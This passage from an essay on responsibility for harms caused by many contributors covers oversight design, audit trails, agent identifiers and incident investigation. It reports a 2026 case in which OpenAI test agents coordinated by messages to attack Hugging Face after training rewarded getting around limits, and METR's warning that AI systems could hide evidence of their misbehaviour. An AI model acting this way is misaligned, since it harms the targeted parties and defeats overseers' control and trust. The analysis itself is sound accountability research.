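Even if everyone agreed on each participant's share, it would not reflect what the owners knew, whether they acted freely or whether they did anything wrong. Braham and van Hees point out that, by the sufficient-set test, people who voted for Al Gore in Florida in 2000 helped cause George W. Bush's victory, since they could have joined Ralph Nader's voters and elected Nader. But they were not responsible for it, because voting for Gore was the choice least likely to help Bush. Mu and Najib say they are not trying to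 formalise moral responsibility.

Shapley shares are better suited to dividing compensation, which has a fixed total. But a court would first have to decide who is liable. If the owner of program 1 made an ordinary, careful sale and the owner of program 2 was deliberately trying to cause a crash, the court could reasonably make the owner of program 2 pay the whole $1.2 million, even though that program's causal share is only 1/6.

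## Assigning responsibility before harm occurs

The methods for calculating shares of responsibility start after a harm has happened. Thompson wants to name people in advance who must monitor how an organisation is set up and fix its problems, because the blame that can be assigned for outcomes such as an oil spill or a banking crisis falls short of the scale of the harm.

### Thompson's overseers

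Thompson argues in the 2017 chapter that many disasters come from an organisation's structure, such as the way it divides up tasks. People who know about a defect and have the power to correct it are responsible if they do nothing. But finding those people raises the problem of many hands again. Many people shaped the structure over a long time, and some have left. The people who knew about the defect may not have been the ones with the power to fix it.

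Thompson therefore proposes what he calls prospective design responsibility. After a failure, investigators distinguish individuals' mistakes from defects in the structure. Someone with authority then appoints specific people to monitor the structure and make or recommend changes. If these overseers neglect this duty and another disaster follows, "we will know whom to blame", however many people contributed to it.

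Overseers need independence and knowledge, which correspond to the two excuses in Thompson's account of blame, compulsion and ignorance. An official who hopes for a job in the industry he regulates is not independent. Legitimate goals, such as producing more energy, can also put pressure on him. Overseers also need enough knowledge to recognise dangerous patterns before they cause harm, which people mostly gain by working in the organisation for years and having friends there who tell them things.

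The two requirements are therefore in tension, as Thompson admits: "Knowing more may require depending more." The staff on call at OpenAI in June 2026 probably understood its tests better than any outsider could, but they worked for the company that wanted the results.

Thompson also concedes that it is ironic to treat a problem of many hands by adding more people. He defends the idea on the grounds that the new people would only do oversight and would have no conflicting interests. He is warier of appointing overseers to oversee other overseers, since someone would then have to oversee those at the top.

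### Three American failures

Thompson tests the idea on three official inquiries. He argues that the 9/11 Commission's refusal to judge individuals also weakened its advice about institutions. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism adviser, had less direct access to the president under George W. Bush than under Bill Clinton. He accused the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, and others of not taking the terrorist threat seriously. If Clarke was right, either Rice neglected her duty or the downgrading of his office had cut her off from warnings. Each problem needs a different remedy, and the commission could not recommend either one without addressing which problem had occurred.

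Thompson thinks an inquiry needs to find out which people made which decisions and what else they could have done, but he doesn't insist that it publish their names. The Commission proposed one post of the kind he favours, a director personally responsible for coordinating the intelligence agencies, but the director never received the necessary authority over budgets and staff.

The commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill had more independence and expertise. It criticised the agency that both regulated and promoted offshore drilling, and the government split the agency into three. Thompson thinks this is not enough, because the people who know most about drilling move in the same circles as the industry. He supports adding a citizens' council with equal standing, whose members would be more willing to challenge the experts.

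In the financial crisis that began in 2007, rating agencies gave their best grades to very risky securities. The banks that sold the securities paid for the ratings, so an agency that gave low ratings risked losing clients. The US Senate approved a plan for an independent board to choose which agency would rate each new security, but Congress dropped it from the final law. The board would not have duplicated the agencies' work by checking the ratings itself. Of Thompson's examples, this one is the most relevant to AI supply chains, because the board would have overseen a relationship between companies rather than the internal workings of any one company.

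### Price limits and the Consolidated Audit Trail

American regulators added two kinds of safeguard to the share markets after the Flash Crash. One stops trading and the other records it.

From 2013, a system of price limits called Limit Up-Limit Down replaced the first five-minute halts for individual shares. For the shares of large companies, it normally forbids trades more than 5% above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. If the price stays at a limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. While the limits are in force, they prevent sales at a cent like those of 6 May 2010, and they act without anyone having to decide whose program is at fault. But when prices plunged at the opening on 24 August 2015, trading paused nearly 1,300 times, mostly in exchange-traded funds, and traders complained that the pauses made the funds harder to price.

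The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a database of orders and trades in American shares and options, which regulators can search. The SEC adopted the rule requiring it in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016. Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail* describes a decade of delays and more than $500 million spent building it. The SEC expected it to cost at most $55 million a year to run, but InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* puts the projected cost for 2025 at over $248 million, before savings reduced it to about $196 million.

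The exchanges jointly run the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) and pass much of the cost on to brokers. The brokers' trade association, SIFMA, complains of "insular decision making" in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*. SIFMA has an interest in brokers paying less, but its complaint fits Thompson's point about diffuse oversight. In July 2025 a federal court struck down the funding plan but put its ruling on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025). The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, now plans to rescind the 2012 rule and is considering whether the agency could take over the database, according to Roland's *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says* (2026). A takeover would at least make clear who is responsible for the database.

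It is hard to say how much the CAT has helped. XBRL International (2026) reports that in March 2026 the SEC approved cuts to functions that regulators seldom used. These cuts suggest that part of the system was not worth its price. Atkins notes in a letter published by Markets Media that the SEC has also stopped collecting customers' personal details. This protects investors if someone steals the data, but an investigator who wants a name presumably has to ask the broker.

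The CAT would let investigators trace how a crash spread through the share markets much more quickly. But it would not have caught Navinder Sarao, because it does not cover futures such as the E-mini. Investigators already had the E-mini's order book, so a missing record was not the problem in his case.

### Identifiers and records for AI agents

A company attacked by an AI agent may not know whose agent it is. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the victim sees what the agent did, while the company hosting the underlying model has logs showing which account was using it. Neither company alone can link the actions to the account. Hugging Face and OpenAI were in this position after the July 2026 attack, until they combined their separate investigations.

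Researchers had proposed remedies before the attack. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) discusses agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) describes identifiers that each belong to a single running copy of a system. An identifier can carry information such as the copy's instructions, its past incidents, and which other copies created it or were created by it. This is an early form of delegation record.

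*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares agent identifiers to the numbers an operating system uses to track running programs, which let an administrator stop one program without shutting down the rest. Services could refuse to deal with agents without identifiers. The paper also warns that attackers could use identifiers to single out particular agents and their users.

These records would have answered different questions about the attack on Hugging Face.

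| Record | What it could have shown | What it would have left out |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier on each agent's requests | That the agents belonged to OpenAI | Everything, if the agents could remove it |
| Record of which program created which | That OpenAI's test had launched them | Which agents gave work to others |
| Log of each agent's messages and commands | Who handed out the work and who found the logins | Why staff let the tests continue |

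A record of which program created which is not enough, because the agent that handed out hundreds of assignments did not create the agents that accepted them. A useful record of delegation would have to include requests between agents with no other connection, as in the lunch order, where X's agent found Y's and Z's in a directory.

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace an agent to an account without needing identifiers. An authorised body, such as a law-enforcement agency, puts a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it, for example an unusual reference code in a support message. It then asks the company hosting the model to search its logs for that phrase within a short period. Investigators can already trace individual incidents by hand, but the researchers argue that there will soon be too many for that. The method can't trace an agent whose owner runs the model on their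 own computers, and it relies on the hosting company to search honestly.

Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, want agents to take part in accountability themselves. Drawing on research about human institutions, they describe accountability much as Bovens does, and note that it can end in a repair as well as a sanction. An agent would have to work out in advance what records to keep in case someone asks it for an account, and it could also demand an account from another agent.

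In the lunch order, X's agent could have asked Z's checker what it had examined before confirming the meal. An honest answer, "a five-word description", would have exposed the danger in time. However, Cranefield and Oren offer a research agenda, not a working system, and sanctions are its weakest part. They expect a rational program to work harder on tasks that may bring a penalty, but that holds only if the penalty affects something the program was built to pursue.

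### Investigators from outside

On 28 July 2026, before its staff examined the Hugging Face attack, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. Under the proposal, investigators would establish what the agents did and whether the agents deceived anyone, look for the causes in training, and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would remove those causes.

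METR says this requires investigators to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. The most thorough investigators would retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears. A full investigation could take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues state that METR's own staff had six days in August and could not run the research model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI's planned remedies were outside their scope, according to the summary that the blog beSpacific (2026) reposted.

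Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI say that, as far as they know, the only outsiders to examine the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports their proposal for a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. The NTSB can demand evidence, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. The AI equivalent would investigate only incidents that met clear criteria, and the law would protect some confidential information.

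Senator Edward Markey has introduced a bill along these lines. It would create a five-member board that could demand evidence and would have to report publicly, and anyone could report near-misses to it anonymously (ExecutiveGov, *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*). The president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them (SC Media, *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*). *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, November 2026) reported on a proposal with support from both parties. Markey's board would deal with cybersecurity, so it would have no reason to examine cases involving rents, petrol prices or a mislabelled salad dressing.

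The NTSB's record shows both the uses and the limits of such a body. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Shepardson (2026) reports in *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* that the NTSB blamed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for letting helicopters fly close to the airport without safeguards, and for failing to review data and act on recommendations. These findings are specific enough to show which decisions to change, even without the names of the people who made them.

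But the NTSB cannot make anyone follow its advice. It had recommended since 2008 that aircraft carry equipment to receive the positions of nearby aircraft, according to WTOP News' *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as 'watered-down'* (2026). In July 2026, a year and a half after the collision, the two houses of Congress were still negotiating rival bills.

### Objections to naming people in advance

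A fair criticism of logs is that they record who acted but not who was at fault. The log of the lunch order would show that Z's agent replied "no allergens found" and X's agent confirmed the meal, but not which company should have obtained the list of ingredients. Thompson's proposal is a good reply to this criticism because it assigns duties beforehand. If X had appointed someone to test how its assistant handles incomplete replies, investigators could compare what that person did with what the job required.

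The reply works only if the logs are reliable and cover people as well as programs. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most sensitive systems. Later that month it reported that two outside testers had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Staff decisions at OpenAI are a separate gap in the logs, which a company could close by having employees write down why they let a test continue.

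A named overseer may also become a scapegoat. A company could give a junior employee an impressive title and no authority, then dismiss her after an accident. Thompson's conditions rule this out in principle, because overseers answer only for neglecting their own task, not for the whole disaster. Someone who lacked information or acted under pressure also has an excuse. In practice, the best protection is probably a written recommendation. The FAA can't easily blame the NTSB for the 2025 collision, because the NTSB's advice was on record. An employee whose warnings stay inside the company lacks this protection, so overseers need a way to publish their warnings or send them to a regulator.

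Thompson says less about the danger that others may relax once someone has the job of watching. The experiments on shared tasks give some reason to expect this. A company could reduce the risk by still requiring its engineers to check their own work, though this would duplicate some effort.

The hardest objection is that nobody oversees a combination of systems that belongs to no single organisation. Where the systems meet in one place, whoever runs that place could oversee them, which partly answers the objection. All E-mini trades pass through the CME, so it could halt them without owning any of the trading programs. The operator of the directory where X's agent found its partners could have a duty to test whether the listed agents work safely together, much as the Senate's board would have overseen dealings between banks and rating agencies. A company that hosts models for many customers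 could also have an oversight role, though it sees only the text that passes through its models.

There is no comparable place for two petrol stations whose programs learn from each other's posted prices. A competition authority could watch the market, but if the law requires an agreement for a violation, it would have no unlawful conduct to order the stations to stop. Agents that deal with each other directly on their owners' computers would be beyond the reach of both the directory and the hosting company. In such cases an overseer needs legal power over the combination of systems, which neither identifiers nor better logs can provide.

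## Whether AI makes the problem new in kind or only larger

An overseer with legal power over several companies' systems would be a new remedy, but that doesn't settle whether the problem is new. Some philosophers think AI can cause harm for which no person could be responsible, however careful everyone had been. Others think AI only adds contributors and confusion to the problem Thompson named in 1980. The table compares the main cases, including the invented lunch order.

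| Case | Contributors | Time from first act to harm | Who could see the whole | Did the systems learn? | One owner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, 1985–87 | One programmer, the maker, hospitals, operators and regulators | Years from the coding, seconds from the operator's typing | AECL, which received the accident reports | No | Yes, of the software |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Over 15,000 trading accounts, plus exchanges and regulators | 13 minutes from the start of the large sale to the low | Nobody; the CME saw only its own market | Not as far as anyone knows | No |
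| German petrol stations, from 2017 | Rival stations, their headquarters and software suppliers | Gradual | Possibly a shared supplier | Unknown | No |
| RealPage | One software company and many landlords | Gradual | RealPage | Unclear | Of the software, not the apartments |
| Lunch order (invented) | A caterer and three software companies | Seconds to confirm the order, longer until the meal | X's agent, but no person | At most before they went on sale | No |
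| Hugging Face, 2026 | About 700 AI agents, OpenAI's staff and outside firms | Four days from the restart of testing, over six weeks from the first warning | OpenAI, though its staff did not connect the signs | Yes, in training and from one another's messages | Yes |

How hard it is to find someone responsible depends more on who owns the systems than on how many contributors there are. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, and one company could answer for all of them, while two petrol stations on the same road may be enough to cause a harm that nobody answers for. Where one company owned the software, outsiders knew whom to ask, even if they never learned which employees had made the decisions.

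These cases aren't a fair sample, however. We know about the real ones because somebody investigated them, so harms that nobody could trace are probably missing.

### Price swings too fast for people

The strongest claim that speed produces something new comes from a study of share prices. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) argue that when trading becomes too fast for people to intervene, the market enters a "new behavioural regime" rather than just repeating old behaviour faster. An earlier version, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), explains how they reached this conclusion.

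The researchers, led by the physicist Neil Johnson, searched records of share prices for sudden swings. They counted a swing when a price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520. Gizmodo's *A new digital world is emerging that's too fast for us* gives the period as January 2006 to February 2011, which is an average of about 14 swings per trading day. Two of the paper's examples lasted 25 milliseconds each. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and most people need about a second to notice a danger and react physically.

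The sizes of the swings that lasted more than a second followed a power law, a regular mathematical rule for how much rarer large moves are than small ones. Prices usually behave this way over longer periods too. The power law stopped fitting when the researchers included swings shorter than about 650 milliseconds for falls and 950 milliseconds for rises. They interpret these as the durations below which people stop taking part and programs alone set the price. Rises were about as common as falls, so a trading rule that applied only to falling prices can't explain the pattern.

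Their explanation is that fast programs crowd into the same strategies. In their model, each program uses the last m price movements to choose among 2^(m+1) strategies. A program that must act within milliseconds has to be simple, so m is small. If 1,000 programs each use the last 3 movements, they share 16 strategies, with an average of about 62 programs per strategy, and many of them will buy or sell at the same moment. If they use the last 12 movements, there are 8,192 strategies, and most programs use one that no other program is using. In a University of Miami press release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), Neil Johnson calls the crowded programs a "cyber mob".

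The model also predicts that the typical swing grows in proportion to the number of programs when they are crowded, and roughly with the square root of that number when strategies greatly outnumber programs. A hundred times as many programs would therefore make swings about 100 times larger in a crowded market, but only about ten times larger in an uncrowded one.

The data don't show who made the trades, so they can't confirm that programs were crowding, and Johnson and colleagues accept that there may be another explanation. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) compares such swings in the US stock market across different years and finds that liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price, is the dominant factor. This fits the E-mini's fall in 2010, which was fastest after the order book had nearly emptied. A thin order book can produce a sudden swing even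 if no two programs use the same strategy, though programs may also be why it is thin.

Even if Johnson and colleagues are right that prices behave in a new way, it doesn't follow that the problem of responsibility is new. In their model, adding programs whose strategies oppose the most popular ones could make the price swings about ten times smaller. An exchange or a regulator could decide on a measure like that in advance, and could be held responsible for failing to.

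### Groups of AI systems

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, makes the broader claim that the risks from groups of advanced AI agents are "distinct from those posed by single agents or less advanced technologies". Agents that each serve their own user faithfully may still come into conflict if the users want different things. Errors that are tolerable in one system can build up across many, and a group may acquire abilities or goals that none of its members has.

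Their claim has some mathematical support. A single program that uses Q-learning, the method in Calvano's pricing experiments, will eventually find its best strategy under modest conditions. When several such programs learn at once, they may cycle through strategies forever. In some models, adding more learners makes chaos the normal result, so a tiny difference at the start leads to a completely different outcome. This limits what people can foresee, because a developer who tested the whole group once might see something different the next time.

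However, most of this research uses small, abstract games with simple programs, and in early 2025 Hammond and colleagues knew of no such chaos in the most advanced AI systems. Their best-known real example of programs driving each other out of control is the Flash Crash, which involved the kind of less advanced technology that they distinguish from AI. They also say that the factors behind these risks are not specific to AI. They have a much better case that groups differ from single agents, and the attack on Hugging Face has since strengthened it. OpenAI designed its test for agents working alone, but the agents organised the attack by exchanging messages.

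Their account of legal liability separates two problems. First, it may be unclear whether anyone is liable for harm caused by even a single agent, if neither its developer nor its user intended the harm or should have expected it. Second, it may be unclear how to divide liability when several agents cause a harm together. They think existing law can help with the second problem, for example through joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect full damages from any one liable party. If they are right, dividing liability among many parties is easier than deciding whether anyone is liable for harm that nobody should have expected.

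### What a difference in kind would require

AI would make the problem new in kind if it passed either of two tests. It passes the blame test if some condition for blame fails for every person involved, even though they all took due care and had all the information anyone could have obtained beforehand. It passes the remedy test if a remedy that used to work stops working, however much effort people put into it.

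The blame test needs a qualification. If nobody could have known how the fire brigade's new material would react with washing powder, everyone involved in the cleaner's death has an excuse, and this can happen without a computer. But a single laboratory test would have permanently removed that ignorance. AI would be different only if it created ignorance that such tests can't remove.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap, discussed in Da Silva's survey *Responsibility Gaps* (2024), helps to separate AI from ordinary bad luck. On his definition, a gap exists if something that is only a minimal agent acts, nobody is responsible for the act, and a human who did the same thing would be responsible. Storms and landslides don't count, because they aren't even minimal agents.

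The comparison with a human being seems to exclude most of the trading on 6 May 2010, because a person selling by hand at the same speed as a high-frequency program would have been no more to blame for the crash than the program's owner was. In the Hugging Face case, a human hacker would certainly have been responsible, but some of OpenAI's staff probably were responsible anyway. The pricing programs are harder to classify, because tacit collusion between human shopkeepers is usually legal and people disagree about whether it is wrong.

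### The case for "only larger"

Llorca Albareda (2024), in *Uncovering the Gap*, argues that the responsibility gap supposedly created by AI reduces to one of two older problems, collective agency or many hands. A later article, *Uncovering the gap* (2025), makes the same case. If an AI system is a moral agent that can bear responsibility, then harm it causes together with people is a matter of collective agency, as it is with a company. If it can't bear responsibility, only the people who built and used it can be responsible, and there are usually many of them. The same is true if machines are moral agents but not responsible, as Floridi and Sanders hold. The argument therefore doesn't depend on settling the moral status of machines.

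The argument identifies the candidates for blame but doesn't show that any of them meets the conditions for it. It also depends on there being many people. Suppose a programmer writes a learning program alone, trains it on her own data and lets it run a robot in her own house, where it injures a guest in a way that she couldn't have foreseen. The question of whether anyone is to blame arises here even though only one person built and used the system. Da Silva likewise observes that responsibility gaps and the problem of many hands may not fully overlap, since some gaps arise in committees of three. A defender could reply that almost nobody builds AI alone. That is true, but the reduction then depends on how companies currently work, which could change.

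Llorca Albareda accepts that AI differs in some ways. People now have to be responsible for large datasets and training criteria, and there are more systems in more parts of life. The Hugging Face case shows why training criteria matter, because OpenAI had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around limits. But the problem could still be only larger, not new in kind, since these differences add tasks that somebody has to take on.

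Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further and argues that AI leaves too many people responsible, not too few. He means that they are answerable, so others can rightly ask them to explain and justify what they did. On his account, people are answerable for a harm if they contributed to causing it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong. He borrows Bernard Williams's example of a careful lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver deserves no blame, but he would wrong the parents if he told them the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care.

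In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs software that makes a car speed up when its sensors detect clear road, but the sensors sometimes mistake a gap in the fog for clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. The car speeds up in fog, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan must both answer for the whole crash, and so must everyone else who contributed, such as testers and regulators. Someone who contributed little may have a weaker obligation to answer, but still has one.

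Kiener argues that we can't question everyone, and that picking out a few people would be arbitrary and unjust. The problem seems less severe than he suggests, because he also allows us to begin with those who bear the most responsibility. After the attack on Hugging Face, starting with whoever approved the restart of testing on 7 July would not be arbitrary. He also thinks people can volunteer to answer, which makes it fair to single them out. Thompson's complaint about leaders who "take responsibility" to end an inquiry is a good reason to keep asking questions after someone volunteers.

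A more serious limit is that Kiener's account makes people answerable only if they had an obligation to guard against the harm. Kiener assumes that everyone who develops or uses AI has this obligation for the normal risks of the activity, which is plausible for cars. But high-frequency traders had no duty to keep the market steady, and it is doubtful that a petrol station has a duty to protect drivers from high prices. If nobody had the duty, nobody is answerable on this account. In the table, this happens mainly where the systems had different owners.

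Critics can also object that being answerable is different from being blameworthy. Kiener replies that a lack of blame is a problem only if we need blame, and that a fair practice of answering may make blame unnecessary, except where the answers reveal that someone was at fault. This reply works if the aim is an explanation or an apology, but it does less for someone who has overpaid for petrol for a year and wants the money back.

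Others reach a similar conclusion. According to Da Silva, Peter Königs calls AI responsibility gaps a "philosophical mirage" because the harm results from developers' or users' recklessness or malice. The chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap need not be a problem.

### The case for "new"

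The term "responsibility gap" in debates about AI goes back to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias 2004). Traditionally, the operator is responsible for a machine that works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. If someone burns down her house with an ordinary candle, it is her fault, but if the candle explodes, it is the manufacturer's. This is fair because the operator knows from the instructions, even unwritten ones, what the product will do, and so has control over it.

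Nobody can write complete instructions for a machine that keeps learning while in use. Matthias imagines lifts in an office tower that adapt to the building's traffic by trial and error. One day they leave an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings since installation. It also couldn't have removed every error in advance, because the lifts improve by making errors. Matthias adds that people can't supervise some machines at all, because the machines react too fast or have information that people lack. He thinks society can't do without such machines, so the responsibility gap will keep growing.

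Thompson's standard of foresight weakens this argument. The manufacturer couldn't predict that particular wait, but it could predict that a lift which learns by trial and error would sometimes leave people waiting, and it could have programmed a maximum wait of five minutes. Someone who lets an aggressive dog run loose is likewise to blame when it bites, even if they couldn't predict whom it would bite. Matthias himself allows, in a footnote, that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without an adequate warning. He also gives an older example of a loss that nobody is responsible for and that society bears. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole during a sandstorm.

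His argument is stronger for general-purpose AI agents than for lifts. A manufacturer can list most of the ways a lift can go wrong and set a limit for each. An agent that can write software, send messages and spend money could do harm in far more ways than its developer can ban one by one. Developers may know that an agent will sometimes cheat without knowing how, which gives them very little to act on.

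AI agents can also form combinations that no person chose, as X's agent did in the lunch order. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a real example. Companies usually manage the risk of working together by vetting their partners and testing their products together, but they can't do either with a partner that their agent finds halfway through a task.

An AI agent's partners may even be people. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for physical jobs. In one February 2026 listing, an agent sought someone to bring its user a cold Pepsi outside a club in Barcelona. Suppose an agent is given a legal instruction, such as to buy furniture cheaply, and pays a courier to collect stolen goods. The user didn't intend a crime, the courier doesn't know about one, and the law doesn't recognise intentions in software. If a person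 had planned the job, that person would be guilty and the courier innocent, but when an agent plans it, no human has the intent that many crimes require.

This scenario comes closest to passing the blame test, but only for crimes that require intent. The user may still have been careless to give the agent a credit card and no limits, and the developer may have been careless to sell it without safeguards. Krook proposes making users and the people they hire liable for widely known risks even without intent, which seems harsh on a courier paid for an ordinary delivery. The scenarios are hypothetical, and some users suspect that RentAHuman is a scam.

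### Testing scale, opacity and speed separately

The arguments for novelty often combine scale, opacity and speed, but the cases don't support all three equally.

More contributors do not always mean a larger gap. In both Calvano's and Keppo's experiments, collusion was weaker among four or five sellers than between two. The attack by 700 agents was easier to attribute than the conduct of two independent shops would be, because the agents had one owner. But scale did remove one remedy, having people read all the evidence. The outside investigators at OpenAI had to rely on AI reviewers, whose summaries may have been too charitable to the agents. Investigators can reduce this problem by reading a random sample themselves, but they might miss a few decisive messages.

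Scale can also turn small, acceptable harms into a large one. For example, ten online services may each stay within their own privacy limits while revealing a little about a person, but together reveal who she is. Hammond and colleagues note that researchers understand fairly well how such privacy losses add up, but know little about how small amounts of unfair treatment accumulate. In either case, no single service is responsible for tracking the total harm. This is the same kind of gap in forward-looking responsibility that Thompson found in government, but with more contributors.

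They also warn that a few AI models may end up making decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents. The agents could then act alike, as the fast traders do in Neil Johnson's model. But if the agents shared an AI model, investigators would also have one developer to question.

AECL's code was secret, but a court could have ordered the company to hand it over, and a competent programmer with enough time could have found the errors. Nobody can read a neural network this way, not even its owner. As Matthias points out, people can only give it test cases and observe what it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to assign responsibility after something goes wrong.

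Opacity is the best argument that AI could pass the blame test, because even full access to a model doesn't tell its developer everything the model will do. But in the real cases, people didn't need to look inside the model to see the danger. OpenAI's staff saw the message board in May and June, and merchants can read Fish's pricing experiments, which need no access to the inside of the model. If the lesson from one model carries over to newer ones, opacity is a good excuse only for the first harm of a particular kind. The lesson did carry over in Fish's experiments, where GPT-5.2 kept prices high in 2026 much as GPT-4 had in 2024, but other kinds of behaviour may change more from one model to the next.

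Long before AI, machines acted too fast for people to intervene. The Therac-25 delivered its fatal dose in Tyler in less than a second, so no operator could have stopped it. The remedy was a hardware interlock that somebody had to install beforehand. In 2010, the CME's automatic pause halted E-mini trading, not a person watching a screen. When a machine acts too fast for anyone to stop it, responsibility therefore moves from whoever was on duty to those who set the limits or failed to set any.

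Most of the newer cases unfolded slowly enough for people to intervene. Pricing programs raise prices over weeks or longer, and OpenAI had more than six weeks between the first warning and the attack. A company can also slow its own agents, for example by requiring a person to approve certain actions.

Speed is a greater difficulty when the programs belong to different owners. In the 2010 flash crash, many firms' systems paused automatically, which protected each firm but left the share markets short of buyers. A safeguard for one owner can harm others, and there is no time to coordinate during a crisis. Hammond and colleagues suggest forcing pauses in the interactions between systems, returning agents to earlier strategies when things go wrong, and controlling when developers update their models. Each of these requires someone with authority over all the systems involved, which the CME had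 over the E-mini and nobody has over petrol stations.

### What each side has to concede

Those who think AI only enlarges the problem have to make an exception for pricing. Competition law relies on finding an agreement, which worked tolerably well because rivals usually had to communicate to keep prices high, and communication leaves evidence. If learning programs can keep prices high without communicating, looking for an agreement can't work, and pricing counts as a new kind of problem under the remedy test. The experiments suggest that they can. The evidence from German petrol stations is weaker, because some rival stations may have used the same supplier. The exception is also limited, because legislators could replace the remedy. They could require companies to submit their pricing programs for testing, as Calvano and colleagues suggest, and give a regulator power to forbid programs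 that punish price cuts.

They also have to concede that some lack of foresight may be permanent. With most older machines, engineers who found a fault could remove it and know it was gone. A developer who retrains a model to stop one kind of misconduct can't be equally sure, even after many tests. This doesn't excuse a company for releasing a dangerous model, but due care now has to include limiting what the system can reach when it goes wrong, as well as finding and fixing faults.

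Simple programs following fixed rules were enough to produce the 2010 Flash Crash, so whatever made responsibility for it hard to assign can't be a special property of learning machines. Those who think AI makes the problem new in kind have to concede this.

They also have to explain why the case with the most capable agents has the clearest owner. OpenAI acknowledged that its models were behind the attack within days of Hugging Face's disclosure. The agents had learned, combined in ways nobody planned, and carried on without supervision, but not everyone had an excuse, because people at OpenAI had seen warnings and let the tests continue. A case would pass the blame test only if separate owners had tested their agents together, found no danger and set sensible limits, and the agents still caused serious harm. None of the cases in the table fits that description.
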